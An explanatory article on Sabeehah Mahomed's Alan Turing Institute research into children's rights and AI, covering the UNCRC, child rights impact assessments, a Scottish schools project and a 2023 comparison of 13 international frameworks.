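# Sabeehah Mahomed's research on children's rights and AI at the Alan Turing Institute

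## Mahomed's role, colleagues and field of research

Sabeehah Mahomed researches the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and has written mainly about children's rights. Mahomed's main publications date from 2023 and 2024 and come from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Mahomed and colleagues there worked with Scottish primary school children on what AI means for them, compared 13 international frameworks on children and technology, and studied national law for the Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation in Strasbourg.

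Mahomed, Aitken and colleagues (2023) observed in *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing* that most frameworks for governing AI focus on how organisations build and use the technology rather than on the needs of particular groups. They argued that children need separate attention because they may use products designed for adults, and because decisions informed by AI now may shape the rest of their lives. Their research therefore assesses AI policy against the rights children already hold under international law. Nearly all of this research is joint work.

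### Training and post

In April 2023 Mahomed was a Research Assistant in Data Justice and Global Ethical Futures at the Turing, according to the speaker biographies for Wong and colleagues' *Exploring Children's Rights and Child-Centred AI*, a talk that Mahomed and three Turing colleagues recorded that month. Data justice is the study of how fairly institutions count, represent and treat people through data about them. Mahomed's work at the time combined engagement sessions on children's rights and AI with research into national and international policy.

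Mahomed holds an MSc with distinction from University College London (UCL) in Digital Humanities, a field that combines computing with the study of culture and society. The master's thesis examined racial bias in AI and public perceptions of it. Mahomed presented part of the thesis in July 2020 at Ethical Innovation for Artificial Intelligence, a conference hosted by UCL and the University of Toronto. Bias is also relevant to Mahomed's later work on children's rights, because a system that learns from past decisions can repeat the unfairness in them, and when that unfairness affects a child, it may breach a treaty right.

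The last dated record of Mahomed's work at the Turing is the *Mapping Study on the rights of the child and artificial intelligence* (Aitken, Mahomed and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the Council of Europe. The study lists Mahomed as one of four people who prepared it for the institute. A Council of Europe committee approved it in May 2024, and the final text is dated 15 October 2024. It gives no job title for Mahomed, who was a Research Assistant in April 2023 but may not have held that title later.

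### The Turing and its Public Policy Programme

The Turing is an independent charity named after the mathematician Alan Turing, with its registered office at the British Library in London. Its stated goals are to advance research in data science and AI, train people in those fields and inform public debate about them.

The Alan Turing Institute set up the Public Policy Programme in 2018 to help governments make use of technologies that depend on collecting, processing or using data, such as AI. The programme's researchers worked with policymakers on how data science could inform policy and improve public services. They believed governments would benefit from these technologies only by making ethics and governance a priority, so the programme included an Ethics and Responsible Innovation theme.

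In November 2023 the Children's Rights and AI team belonged to that theme. According to Mahomed and colleagues, the team studied how AI affects children's rights and how to protect those rights, and tried out ways to involve children in decisions about the technology. Its partners included UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and the Scottish AI Alliance, which is responsible for carrying out Scotland's AI strategy. A year later Oxford CCAI, a research group on child-centred AI, referred to a "Children and AI team" at the Turing, which was then starting a study of generative AI with money from the LEGO Group.

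The institute has since reorganised. By September 2025 both co-directors of the Public Policy Programme had left, and a peer had asked in the House of Lords about its potential closure (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). In October the Turing launched a new research programme on defence and national security, the environment and health (Horton, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*, 2025). Computer Weekly reported that the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects outside the new strategy.

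### Colleagues

Four people recur beside Mahomed's name, and they come from different disciplines.

Mhairi Aitken is a sociologist who studies the role the public can play in deciding how organisations use data. Before joining the Turing, Aitken spent nine years at the University of Edinburgh working on the social and ethical aspects of health data research, then worked on machine learning in banking at Newcastle University. Aitken was an Ethics Research Fellow at the Turing in April 2023. By July 2025, Aitken was a Senior Ethics Fellow and led the institute's research on children and AI, according to the University of Glasgow's *Mhairi Aitken* (2025). Aitken worked with Mahomed on all the outputs below.

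Morgan Briggs, who trained as a data scientist, does too. Briggs had worked on AI explainability, which means explaining to people, in terms they can understand, why a system reached its decision. That work built on guidance that the Turing produced with the UK's data protection regulator. A speaker page for the March 2023 Scottish AI Summit describes Briggs as co-leader of the ethics theme's work on children's rights.

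Janis Wong has a law degree from the London School of Economics and an interdisciplinary doctorate in computer science from the University of St Andrews. Wong's doctoral research was on ways people can protect their personal data under existing law. Wong was a postdoctoral researcher at the Turing in 2023 and took part in the talk, the Scottish project and the comparison of 13 frameworks. The Council of Europe study does not list Wong among the people who prepared it.

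Ayça Atabey appears only in the two later outputs, the framework comparison and the Council of Europe study. Atabey is a lawyer whose research covers data protection, AI regulation and fairness in the design of technology for children. According to the author note in an article by Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, Atabey was at the University of Edinburgh and the Digital Futures for Children centre at LSE, and was due to take up a lectureship at Newcastle University.

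### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

AI can affect children who do not use it. Aitken and colleagues mention that public bodies may use it to identify which children or families need intervention from social services. The system works on records that adults have compiled, and its output may determine whether a social worker visits. The child has not agreed to this and may never learn that a computer was involved. Researchers had looked at this use before Mahomed's publications. The Alan Turing Institute's *Public policy impacts* lists a January 2020 ethics review of machine learning in children's social care, which recommended a cautious and inclusive approach.

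The team assesses cases like this against the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC), the 1989 treaty that sets out what states owe to children. Article 1 defines a child, with few exceptions, as anyone under 18. Nearly every state has ratified the treaty, including all 46 members of the Council of Europe. Ratification binds a state in international law. Some states also incorporate the treaty into domestic law so that people can rely on it in national courts, and Scotland was preparing to do this while the Turing team worked in its schools. The treaty places duties on governments, and these duties affect toy manufacturers and social media companies mainly through the laws that governments pass.

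The UNCRC has 54 articles, and Mahomed and colleagues picked out nine for close analysis in their comparison of frameworks.

Article 2 requires states to secure the treaty's rights for every child without discrimination, whatever the race, sex, language, religion, disability or other status of the child or the child's parents. In the social services case, a system could discriminate by treating a large file as a sign of danger. Poorer families tend to have more data on record because they have more contact with public services, so such a system would single out their children.

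Under Article 3, in all actions concerning children, "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration". The word "a" means that a child's interests must weigh heavily but are not the only consideration, so officials still have to judge them against others. The same child's interests may also conflict with each other. An early visit might prevent serious harm, but a mistaken one might frighten a family away from help it needs.

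Article 12 gives any child who is capable of forming views the right to express them on matters affecting the child. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but the child does not have the right to decide. Article 13 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information. This supports the right in Article 12, since a child who does not know that a system exists can hardly form a view on it. The team relies on Article 12 more than once because it provides the legal basis for asking schoolchildren about AI policy.

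The other five articles cover abuse and exploitation. Article 19 obliges states to protect children from violence, abuse and neglect by parents or other carers. Article 32 concerns economic exploitation, Article 34 sexual exploitation and abuse, and Article 35 abduction, sale and trafficking. Article 36 covers every other form of exploitation that harms a child's welfare. Mahomed and colleagues count the sale of children's personal data, profiling and closely targeted advertising as economic exploitation. This takes some interpretation, because the detailed provisions of Article 32 deal with minimum ages, hours and conditions for child labour. Article 36 is broad enough to include much of what Article 32 might not cover.

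Article 16, on privacy, is not among the nine, although privacy is a concern when companies and public bodies hold data about children. The authors named privacy and data protection as subjects for later comparison.

The UNCRC dates from 1989 and does not mention algorithms. In 2021, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, addressed this gap with General Comment No. 25, which explains how states should apply the treaty in the digital environment through legislation, policy and other measures. The comment covers digital technology as a whole, including AI. It creates no new rights and does not bind states as the treaty does, but it carries authority as the committee's interpretation of duties they have already accepted. In *Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General comment No. 25*, Sylwander (2026) examined the comment's influence on the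 European Union, the Council of Europe, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and a major engineering standards body, as well as on national policy and legislation.

Like Mahomed's group, Wayne Holmes of UCL starts from the treaty in *AI, education, and children's rights*, a 2025 article arguing that researchers and policymakers mostly overlook how AI in education affects those rights. Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO) published a children's rights review of AI, *Policy spotlight on Artificial Intelligence*, also in 2025.

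### Child rights impact assessments

A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) is a structured check of how a policy, product or system would affect children's rights. It turns the treaty's general language into questions that an official or a company can answer about a particular plan, preferably before anyone signs a contract or writes much code.

Suppose a council is deciding whether to buy the social services system. The assessors would first describe what the system does, what data it uses and which children it would affect, directly or indirectly. They would gather evidence and ask children and families for their views. Then they would check the system against each relevant article. They would ask whether it flags some groups more often than their circumstances justify, and who checks a flag before a social worker acts on it. They would also ask whether a child or parent can find out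 about a flag and object, and whether the supplier may reuse the records to build other products. If the answers are bad, they would propose changes or advise the council to drop the plan. A thorough CRIA also includes publishing the results and reviewing the system once it is running, because its effects on children may differ from the forecast.

European data protection law already requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) overlaps with this but has a wider scope, because a system could handle data lawfully and securely and still leave a child with no say in a decision, or direct help away from the children who need it most. The Alan Turing Institute reported that in late 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a method, developed by Turing researchers, for assessing the risks of AI to human rights in general. A CRIA covers questions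 specific to childhood, such as whether a product suits a user's age or whether a record made at six should still count at sixteen.

### Outputs, 2023 to 2024

The Turing's repository lists the Scottish report as *Exploring Children's Rights and AI*, by Aitken, Briggs and colleagues, with Mahomed third of eight authors. It gives the date as March 2021, which cannot be right because the abstract describes work that began in 2022. The Turing team dated its own contribution to the published report April 2023.

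In the list below, "led" means that Mahomed is the first-named author.

- April 2023: *Exploring Children's Rights and Child-Centred AI*, a recorded talk by Wong, Aitken, Briggs and Mahomed. Not led by Mahomed.
- Spring 2023: Children’s Parliament's *Exploring Children’s Rights and AI* (2023), the summary report on the first stage of the Scottish project, from a Scottish children's rights organisation. Wong, Mahomed, Aitken and Briggs signed the Turing's reflections in it. Not led by Mahomed.
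- November 2023: *AI, Children’s Rights, & Wellbeing*, the comparison of 13 frameworks, by Mahomed, Aitken, Atabey, Wong and Briggs. Led by Mahomed.
- May 2024, final text October 2024: *Mapping Study on the rights of the child and artificial intelligence*, prepared for the Council of Europe by Aitken, Mahomed, Briggs and Atabey. Not led by Mahomed.

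## Research with UK public bodies and Scottish schoolchildren

The Turing team began its research on children and AI by interviewing adults. In 2020 UNICEF and the Government of Finland produced draft guidance on child-centred AI, which means AI that is designed, used and governed in a way that considers children's rights and includes children in the decisions. The draft set out nine requirements, such as supporting children's development and treating them fairly. UNICEF then invited governments and companies to try the guidance and report what worked.

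Eight pilots followed. One of them, according to UNICEF's *Pilot testing 'Policy Guidance on AI for Children'*, was Hello Baby, a programme in Allegheny County in the United States that uses existing administrative records to sort the families of newborns into tiers of support. This is a working system similar to the social services one discussed above. The Turing ran another pilot. Its researchers were expanding their guide to AI ethics for public-sector staff and wanted to know what made child-centred AI difficult for the organisations that would have to put it into practice.

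### Interviews with public bodies, 2021

Between June and August 2021 the team held 14 semi-structured interviews, each about an hour long, with UK organisations in health, education, regulation and other sectors. They asked how each organisation used AI, which policies it applied, how it handled data protection law, and how children and families should be involved when a system uses their data. Mahomed did not co-write the UNICEF case study, which policy researcher Eleonore Pauwels wrote with Briggs, Aitken and their Turing colleague David Leslie.

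Briggs, Aitken and Leslie reported in *Is the public sector ready for child-centred AI?* that the interviewees were keen to protect children's rights and to talk to children about AI, but were much less sure how to do so. Organisations were unclear about how to apply the principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European data protection law, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. They also faced a growing amount of guidance on children and AI and did not know which document to use. They wanted the documents to be coordinated, and they wanted UNICEF's guidance to be more practical, with recommendations for each sector and a version that children could read.

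Fourteen interviews are enough to find a problem but too few to show how common it is. The interviewees also believed that the public had a poor grasp of data, but their opinion does not measure public understanding. The Turing had contributed to the guidance it was testing, although the interviewees' criticisms suggest that they still spoke frankly.

The interviews contributed to a Turing workbook on children's data, which added to the many documents that public bodies had complained about. Mahomed's later research addressed this complaint more directly. In their April 2023 talk, Wong and colleagues said many public bodies wanted to engage children but did not know where to start, and they looked to existing international frameworks for an answer. That year, the same four researchers, with Mahomed as first author, posted a preprint, *Navigating Children's Rights and AI in the UK*, on Research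 Square.

### Scottish schools, 2022 to 2023

Briggs and colleagues acknowledged that the interviews had covered only one perspective, and they planned to hear from children next. The opportunity came in Scotland, where the AI strategy of March 2021 had referred to UNICEF's guidance and to the particular issues that AI raised for children. The Scottish AI Alliance, which was responsible for the strategy, recounts in *Exploring Children’s Rights in AI* that it approached Children's Parliament, an organisation with more than 25 years' experience of creative and play-based work with children. The Turing was still working on the UNICEF pilot at the time.

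The Turing paid for the first stage of the project, from June 2022 to March 2023. Staff from the Turing and Children's Parliament ran a day of workshops at each of four primary schools, in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Shetland and the Stirling area. In total, 87 children aged 7 to 11 took part. Children's Parliament then chose 13 of them as "Investigators", who met on six 90-minute video calls and reported what their classmates thought. Between calls, the classes worked through packs of activities called Missions. Wong, Mahomed, Aitken and Briggs wrote that they had travelled around Scotland to work with all 87 children.

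The Turing researchers had to teach the children about AI before asking for their opinions of it, because most did not know what it was. Of the 87 children, 78 answered a survey before the first workshops, and only 11 of them were confident that they knew what AI is and does, Children's Parliament reported. One ten-year-old in Edinburgh thought the school bell was probably AI. The researchers explained recommendation systems using YouTube, and introduced machine learning through a game in which the children wrote rules for an AI cat flap.

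In a later Mission, the Playground Predictor, the children had to think like an AI system. They collected data at their own schools and used it to predict what playground equipment each school would need. Older children used the playground more, so the predictions favoured what they liked. A ten-year-old in Stirling objected that "it was only the older kids who got to have what they wanted". If a school bought equipment based on these predictions, younger children would have even less reason to use the playground, and the next round of data would favour older children even more. Engineers call this a feedback loop, and it can also affect policing or social services.

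The children found other weaknesses when the adults showed them real uses of AI. One system used data from children's early years to make decisions about their needs, and the children said it would need newer information. A nine-year-old in Shetland wondered whether Face ID would still recognise a phone's owner as they grew up. Others asked how facial recognition works with identical twins, and whether it was fair for companies to collect information about children at all.

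The children liked the idea of using AI to clean up waste or plant trees, and 60 of the children who answered the survey felt positive about joining the project. But they worried about decisions that nobody could reverse, and about AI taking their parents' jobs. In March 2023 the Investigators presented their work at the Scottish AI Summit in Glasgow to an audience drawn from more than 400 AI professionals.

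### Calls to action, 2023 to 2024

The Scottish AI Alliance funded the second stage, which ran until March 2024 in the same four schools. This time 93 children aged 8 to 12 took part, most of them returning from the first year, with 12 Investigators. Each school worked on one theme with an organisation that used or taught about AI. This let Children's Parliament and its partners see how children responded to particular projects.

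The Stirling class worked with doctors and researchers who were developing a system that uses video to help diagnose seizures in infants. The children were more willing to share their data when it would help sick people, and several liked the idea of AI reaching countries where healthcare is scarce. But they did not want strangers to see their bodies. One child pointed out that people may be ashamed of what is wrong with them. The group preferred the researchers to train the system on avatars or moving stick figures instead of real footage, and most thought children should be asked for consent. Soon afterwards, the researchers asked the Investigators to comment on a text explaining the system to children.

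Children in Glasgow tried to identify people from supposedly anonymous data and were shocked at how easy it was. Children in Edinburgh considered versions of an imaginary maths app that collected more and more data, eventually including brainwave readings to track their attention. They were broadly happy for a teacher to see their results, less happy for parents or companies to see them, and doubtful that the app could tell what they were feeling.

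The Investigators turned the classes' views into 12 calls to action:

- On fairness and bias, they asked adults to consult children when designing or using AI, to involve many different people in its development, and to make sure it does not harm children's rights.
- On safety and security, they called for rules on what data companies may gather about children, a ban on training AI with children's data without asking them, and clearer information for children.
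- On AI in education, they asked decision-makers to consider neurodivergent children, supported teachers who use AI to make lessons fun, and said that AI should support teachers but not replace them.
- On learning about AI, they wanted it in the curriculum, wanted more children to understand it, and wanted teachers to learn about both AI and children's rights.

Counts of the children involved vary. Wong and colleagues reported over 120 pupils in April 2023, when the second stage had barely begun. Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026) gives the final count as 116 children in the main investigation and 140 in the whole project. Since 87 took part in the first year and 93 in the second, about 64 must have taken part in both.

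### Teaching materials and policy, 2024 to 2026

In the last stage, the team turned the calls to action into materials for adults and schools. Children's Parliament produced five online modules for people who work with AI and a pack of six lessons for teachers of 8- to 12-year-olds. Two classes wrote scripts for animated videos to go with the lessons. The team also ran national surveys of 1,269 children and 507 school staff, which showed that children were not learning about AI at school and that teachers lacked the materials to teach it.

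Teachers and others downloaded the lesson materials 4,722 times in the first six months, and people opened the modules for AI professionals 812 times over a similar period. These figures measure interest rather than learning, and Children's Parliament accepted in January 2026 that it was too early to report lasting effects on pupils.

The evidence of influence on policy is better. From August 2024 Children's Parliament sat on a working group that drew up a curriculum framework for AI in Scottish schools. Judy Robertson, a University of Edinburgh professor who worked on the framework, credited Children's Parliament with putting children's rights at the centre of it. The Scottish Government was also completing guidance for teachers that drew on the children's views, including their demand that AI should support teachers, not replace them. Officials were still considering the call to put AI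 in the curriculum as part of a wider review of what schools teach.

Mahomed's documented role was mainly in the first stage. The foreword to the final report includes thanks to Mahomed, Aitken, Briggs and Wong, but does not describe what each of them did in the later stages.

### The case for children's participation

Article 12 gives children a right to be heard whether or not their views improve decisions. Mahomed and the other Turing researchers also argue that listening to children leads to better decisions. In their 2023 reflections on the Scottish project, they wrote that people often notice AI's effects on children only in retrospect, and that children's own accounts could guide policymakers and developers sooner. Mahomed, Aitken and Krook expressed the same idea in the title of a Turing blog post that year, "What can children teach us about AI?"

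Much of the interest in teaching children about AI comes from a wish to train the future workforce. In *Engaging children with AI ethics*, Aitken and Briggs (2022) argue that children should also learn to be a "critical public", able to hold AI systems and their developers to account, and that they can do this while they are still children.

Wong and colleagues cite examples of harm to argue for children's participation. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to help set grades for pupils whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and withdrew the results after protests. Mental health chatbots have mishandled children's reports of sexual abuse, and smart toy companies have sold recordings of children's voices. These cases show that adults have failed to protect children, but not that consulting children would have prevented the failures. Pupils might well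 have warned Ofqual that it was unfair to mark down a strong student because of a school's past results. But regulation would probably do more than consultation to stop a toy company from selling recordings of children.

The Scottish sessions are better evidence, though some of what the children said, such as their points about biased training data and feedback loops, was already familiar to researchers, and the Turing team had designed the Playground Predictor exercise to bring such problems out. The children added more when they spoke from their own experience. An adult designing a medical system would think of privacy, but might overlook a child's shame about illness or not know that children would prefer avatars or stick figures to real footage. These were small, specific points that the Stirling researchers could use.

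The research involved only four schools, too few to represent children across Scotland, let alone elsewhere. The Investigators were even less typical, because staff picked children who were enthusiastic or who might benefit from taking part. Children's Parliament included city, rural and island schools to widen the range of views, and its national survey later reached many more children. Even so, the 12 calls to action are better read as considered requests from about a hundred children who had spent months on the subject than as a poll of Scottish children.

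Adult influence on the answers is a more serious problem. The Turing supplied the ten questions that guided the first stage, and its researchers chose the case studies. They taught the children about fairness and bias, and "Fairness and Bias" then became one of the children's four themes. In Glasgow, the adults asked whether companies needed more rules about the data they collect. Over three quarters of the group agreed, but Children's Parliament reported that the children could not confidently explain why. A demand for such rules became one of the calls to action.

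The researchers reply that children have a right to learn about something before adults ask for their views on it. Findings from the second year offer some support for this. Most of the Shetland class were new to the project, and they talked mainly about passwords, strangers online and AI taking over. Children elsewhere who had studied AI for longer were more likely to raise how companies use data. The teaching shaped what the children said, but those who had not had it were repeating school lessons on internet safety and ideas from popular culture, so they were not free of adult influence either. Researchers could still separate the effects of teaching from the children's own priorities by recording their views before and after each lesson, and by giving some classes different case studies.

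A consultation may also change nothing. UNICEF says in *Global Forum on AI for Children* that engagement should be continuous and that what children say should affect products or policy. Several of the Scottish children doubted that their views would have any effect. When their class in Shetland discussed writing to the government, one child predicted, "They're not going to react to some letter from some nine-year-old." Children's Parliament took this as a warning to decision-makers that they should listen seriously to children and tell them what happened to their ideas.

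The project did better than that child expected, at least in education and at the Stirling researchers' hospital partners, who are setting up a group of young people and parents to advise on research. But all the organisations in the second stage had volunteered and had worked with children before. Children's Parliament named this as a limitation and asked how the approach could spread to organisations that have never consulted a child. The calls about company data face a further obstacle because Scottish ministers can change what schools teach, but data protection law is a matter for the UK Parliament.

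## The 2023 comparison of 13 international frameworks

The UK public bodies that the Turing team interviewed in 2021 felt they lacked clear or consistent guidance on children's rights and AI. Mahomed and four colleagues responded to this concern in *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing*, published in November 2023, which compares 13 of the international documents a public body might consult. The paper calls these documents "frameworks", a term it uses for recommendations, policy briefs, tools and concept notes as well as binding rules, provided they are meant to inform policy.

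### Selection and coding

Mahomed and colleagues reviewed more than 30 frameworks from around the world. They then kept only those that transnational organisations had published in English between January 2018 and June 2023. They left out journal articles and anything written for a single country, because companies build and sell AI across borders and its effects on children cross borders too.

Of the thirteen documents that remained, five came from UNICEF or Innocenti, its research office. Two came from the United Nations itself: General Comment No. 25 and a policy brief on a proposed Global Digital Compact. The African Union, the Council of Europe, the OECD, UNESCO and the World Economic Forum produced one each. The last was a report on consultations with children by Western Sydney University and the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online.

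The authors drew themes from the UNCRC, their background reading and their own work with children, and sorted them into three groups: children's rights, children's wellbeing, and child-centred recommendations and policies. Each theme became a code, a label that a researcher attaches to a passage of text. The wellbeing group had six codes, including risks to children, benefits to children, and the importance of children's voices. Within the rights group, the authors also coded separately for non-discrimination, best interests, the child's views and exploitation.

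Several of the authors coded the documents over about four weeks in NVivo, a program for labelling and sorting text. They agreed on definitions, coded once and measured how closely their labels matched. After discussing their differences, they coded twice more, and by the end they agreed 86% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret alone. If two people each labelled a random 5% of a document, they would agree on about 90% of it, because both would leave most of the text unlabelled. Researchers therefore also calculate kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Mahomed and colleagues describe their final kappa as good and strong but do not report the number.

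### Percentage coverage

The main measure in the comparison is percentage coverage, the share of a document's text that the coders assigned to a theme. Suppose they label 3,000 characters of a 10,000-character guideline as dealing with risks to children. The guideline's coverage of risks would be 30%, while a 100,000-character report with 6,000 characters on risks would have coverage of only 6%.

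Counting mentions instead would probably have put the longer report ahead, because it has twice as much text about risks. The 13 documents vary in length, and the authors chose coverage so that long ones would not score highly just for being long. The same passage can count towards several themes, so a document's percentages need not add up to 100.

The results appear in two heatmaps, tables that use colour to show bands of coverage. One covers the eight main themes in bands about 20 percentage points wide. The other covers the four groups of rights on a much finer scale, with the top band starting at 15%, because even a document largely about children's rights may have only a few pages on any one group.

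### What the documents cover

All 13 documents mention children's rights, but fewer than half devote more than 50% of their text to them. This is a demanding threshold for some documents, such as UNESCO's recommendation, which covers the ethics of AI for everybody. More tellingly, many of the low-scoring documents treated children's rights as an abstract consideration or merged them with human rights in general, which leaves out what is particular to children, such as the duty to weigh a child's views according to age and maturity. In the 2021 version of *Policy Guidance on AI for Children*, the guidance that the Turing helped to pilot, UNICEF had already complained that most AI policies made only cursory mention of children. The comparison suggests that this complaint applied even to some documents selected for their relevance to children.

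The documents agree most on protecting children from exploitation, which all of them support. Their specific concerns include online sexual abuse and companies making money from children's data. They say much less about harm by governments. Most call on governments to regulate others, and few warn governments about their own conduct. The African Union's concept note is an exception, as it cautions states against unethical surveillance and internet shutdowns. The omission elsewhere is serious because a council that uses AI to select families for intervention may itself breach a child's rights.

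On discrimination, most documents concentrate on race, gender and disability. The children in the 5Rights consultation also worried about poverty, religion, where a child lives, and services that are not available in a child's first language.

About half of the 13 publishers' documents drew on direct work with children, but these gave little detail about their methods. Mahomed and colleagues found no guidance in any of them on how to involve children meaningfully. UK public bodies were supposed to consult these documents, and how to involve children was one of the main questions they had asked.

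The children consulted were mostly enthusiastic about technology, but almost all the documents focus on risks. The comparison presents this as a reason to involve children more. Adults who think mainly about risks may neglect things that matter to children. In the 5Rights consultation, for example, children connected access to technology with a sense of agency and with learning about their rights. The mismatch does not prove that the adults were wrong, since preventing harm is one of the main purposes of policy, and a child who enjoys a video app may have no idea how it profiles its users.

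Six of the documents mention child rights impact assessments (CRIAs): both UN documents, two of UNICEF's, and those of the Council of Europe and the OECD. General Comment No. 25 is the most emphatic, recommending that states make the assessments mandatory and publish them. Elsewhere the policy recommendations tend to be general, which the authors attribute to the documents' international audience. Positions on accountability differ widely. The African Union's note calls for binding regulation of technology companies, while some documents do not discuss liability.

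Some subjects hardly appear in the frameworks. Only UNICEF's 2021 guidance connects the environmental impact of AI, such as its carbon footprint, with children's wellbeing. UNESCO also discusses environmental damage, but not what it means for children. Only three documents explicitly refer to children under two, although programmes such as Hello Baby in Allegheny County already use data about the families of newborns. There is also little or no discussion of whether a given technology is needed. The documents mostly treat the spread of AI as inevitable, whereas a proper CRIA leaves open the possibility of not buying the system.

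### Rights and wellbeing

Most of the 13 documents neither define wellbeing nor distinguish it from rights. Mahomed and colleagues take the distinction from one that does, a 2022 report by UNICEF Innocenti on technology and play. Rights are principles about how everyone should treat children, while wellbeing is how an individual child is experiencing life. Respect for rights tends to support wellbeing, but a child whose rights are all respected may still be unhappy.

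A child can also be happy while their rights are being violated. For example, they may love a game whose maker secretly sells records of everything they do in it. If a regulator judged the game by wellbeing alone, the company could defend itself with a survey showing that players are happy. Under the UNCRC, the child has a claim even without any sign of distress, and the state has a duty to act on it. A government cannot owe a child happiness in the same way, though it can measure wellbeing and use the results to decide where help is needed.

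The paper recommends separating children's rights from wellbeing more clearly, but its own coding does not quite do so. Its wellbeing group includes children's voices, which Article 12 protects as a right, and digital inclusion, which the paper connects with non-discrimination. The code for "sociotechnical and wellbeing considerations" also includes social and cultural rights. The overlap reflects how closely the two subjects are connected in practice, but it prevents the heatmaps from showing precisely how much of a document concerns rights and how much concerns wellbeing.

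### Protection and autonomy

The African Union's concept note for the 2023 Day of the African Child is one of the few documents in the comparison to require that children take part in decisions about digital technology. The African Union also asks that children of varied identities be included. But Mahomed and colleagues found little or nothing in the note about children's autonomy. They describe its approach as mainly paternalistic and protective, with a strong focus on online grooming, harassment and sexual exploitation.

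Children in the 5Rights consultation repeatedly objected to this sort of approach. They thought people in authority were too restrictive, and they wanted more freedom to use technology responsibly.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because participation is different from autonomy. For example, Article 12 requires adults who are considering banning a messaging app to ask a teenager's opinion and take it seriously, but it does not rule out banning the app anyway. The children in the consultation were asking for some control over their own use of technology, which Article 12 does not give them.

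Mahomed and colleagues point out that war, displacement, trafficking and weak law enforcement put children in parts of Africa at exceptional risk of exploitation. At the time, 20 of the continent's 55 countries had no data protection law or no authority to enforce one. They accept that protection may have been a necessary first step there, but argue that policymakers should balance it with children's agency from the start. The principle is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how to strike that balance. A rule suited to a 16-year-old organising a climate campaign online may be dangerous for a nine-year-old contacted by a stranger, and most of the documents treat everyone under 18 as one group.

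### Limits of the method

Coverage measures how much space a subject gets, not the quality of the text or whether anyone has to obey it. General Comment No. 25 recommends compulsory CRIAs in only a few lines, but those lines carry the authority of the committee that monitors the UNCRC. A think-tank could write 20 pages in favour of the same idea and score far higher with much less effect. Mahomed and colleagues partly compensate by discussing the content of the recommendations, including which ones call for binding rules, but they do not list this weakness among the limitations in their appendix.

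They do concede a more technical problem, which is that NVivo calculated coverage over whole files, including white space, references and appendices. In the invented example above, adding 5,000 characters of references to the short guideline would cut its coverage of risks from 30% to 20%, even though its advice would be the same.

The type of document also affects the scores. The coders counted direct quotations from children towards the theme of children's voices, so a report on a consultation was bound to score well on that theme. The 5Rights report also fed into General Comment No. 25, so two of the 13 documents came out of the same process. The Council of Europe and African Union documents do not mention AI, as noted in the appendix. They discuss digital technology in general, so their omitting a problem specific to AI is weaker evidence of neglect.

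The authors admit that some organisations appear more often than others, but they do not discuss the weight this gives to UNICEF, which together with its research office, Innocenti, produced five of the 13 documents. The Turing had piloted UNICEF's guidance, and in the acknowledgements the authors thank UNICEF's Steven Vosloo, who co-wrote one of the five, for suggestions. UNICEF was also prominent in a 2023 LSE guide to five key sources on AI and children, which put its guidance first. UNICEF's prominence does not seem to have distorted the comparison's finding on CRIAs. If UNICEF and Innocenti count as one publisher, four of the eight publishers mention the assessments in at least one document, which is close to the proportion of documents that mention them, six out of 13.

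The geographical bias is harder to correct. The authors acknowledge that most of the organisations have their headquarters in Europe or North America, and that the study covered only documents in English. They add that experts in wealthy countries may not understand the daily lives of the disadvantaged children they write about. They propose similar studies of frameworks from other regions, especially less developed countries. They also acknowledge that their 13 documents may not represent everything transnational bodies have published on the subject.

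The comparison is most useful for showing what the frameworks leave out. Seven of the 13 never mention a child rights impact assessment (CRIA), and none explains how to consult children. Anyone can check these findings by reading the documents. A difference between 30% and 45% coverage is much less informative when the two documents are of different kinds.

### New guidance since 2023

The 5Rights Foundation has made the most direct use of the comparison. Its *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) cites the comparison as identifying a regulatory gap and calling for its findings to be put into practice. This is somewhat stronger than the original wording, in which Mahomed and colleagues named practical application as a subject for future research. Ayça Atabey, who co-wrote the 2023 comparison, contributed to the code.

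The code is a procedure for organisations that build, adapt or use AI. They first decide whether a system affects children. This includes systems trained on children's data and systems that influence adults' decisions about children, so a tool that advises social workers would count even if no child used it. An organisation that decides its system doesn't affect children must record that decision and review it if the intended use changes. If the system does affect children, the organisation follows the code through every stage, from planning and data collection to monitoring, complaints and retirement.

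Much of the 5Rights Foundation's code fills gaps found in the 2023 comparison. The foundation tells developers to set clear objectives before they consult children, bring in specialists if they lack the skills, and tell the children what happened to their suggestions. It recommends simulated child users for some tests, to avoid exposing real children to harm. The code is voluntary for now, so the companies most likely to adopt it are those already willing to make an effort for children.

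The 2021 version of UNICEF's guidance had nine requirements and opened with children's development and wellbeing. Version 3.0, published in 2025 as *Guidance on AI and children*, has ten and opens with regulation, oversight and compliance. It adds material on AI companions, child labour in the AI supply chain, AI-generated sexual abuse material and the environmental effects of AI on children. UNICEF also drew on a study with children and caregivers in 12 countries, a broader range of sources than the expertise mostly from the Global North that worried Mahomed and colleagues. But the seventh requirement puts best interests, development and wellbeing under one heading, so the guidance still mixes rights with wellbeing.

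Measuring wellbeing also remains difficult. In *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres*, Meng (2026) split the requirements in the new guidance into 353 sentence-level units and used three automated coders to score them for gaps in evidence, causal explanation, governance and measurable indicators. Children's wellbeing and development, explainability and accountability all scored as more prone to gaps than privacy. This evidence is tentative. The coders' near-perfect agreement is unsurprising because they applied similar rules with stricter or looser thresholds, and the ranking of the requirements shifted noticeably when Meng changed the weights given to each kind of gap.

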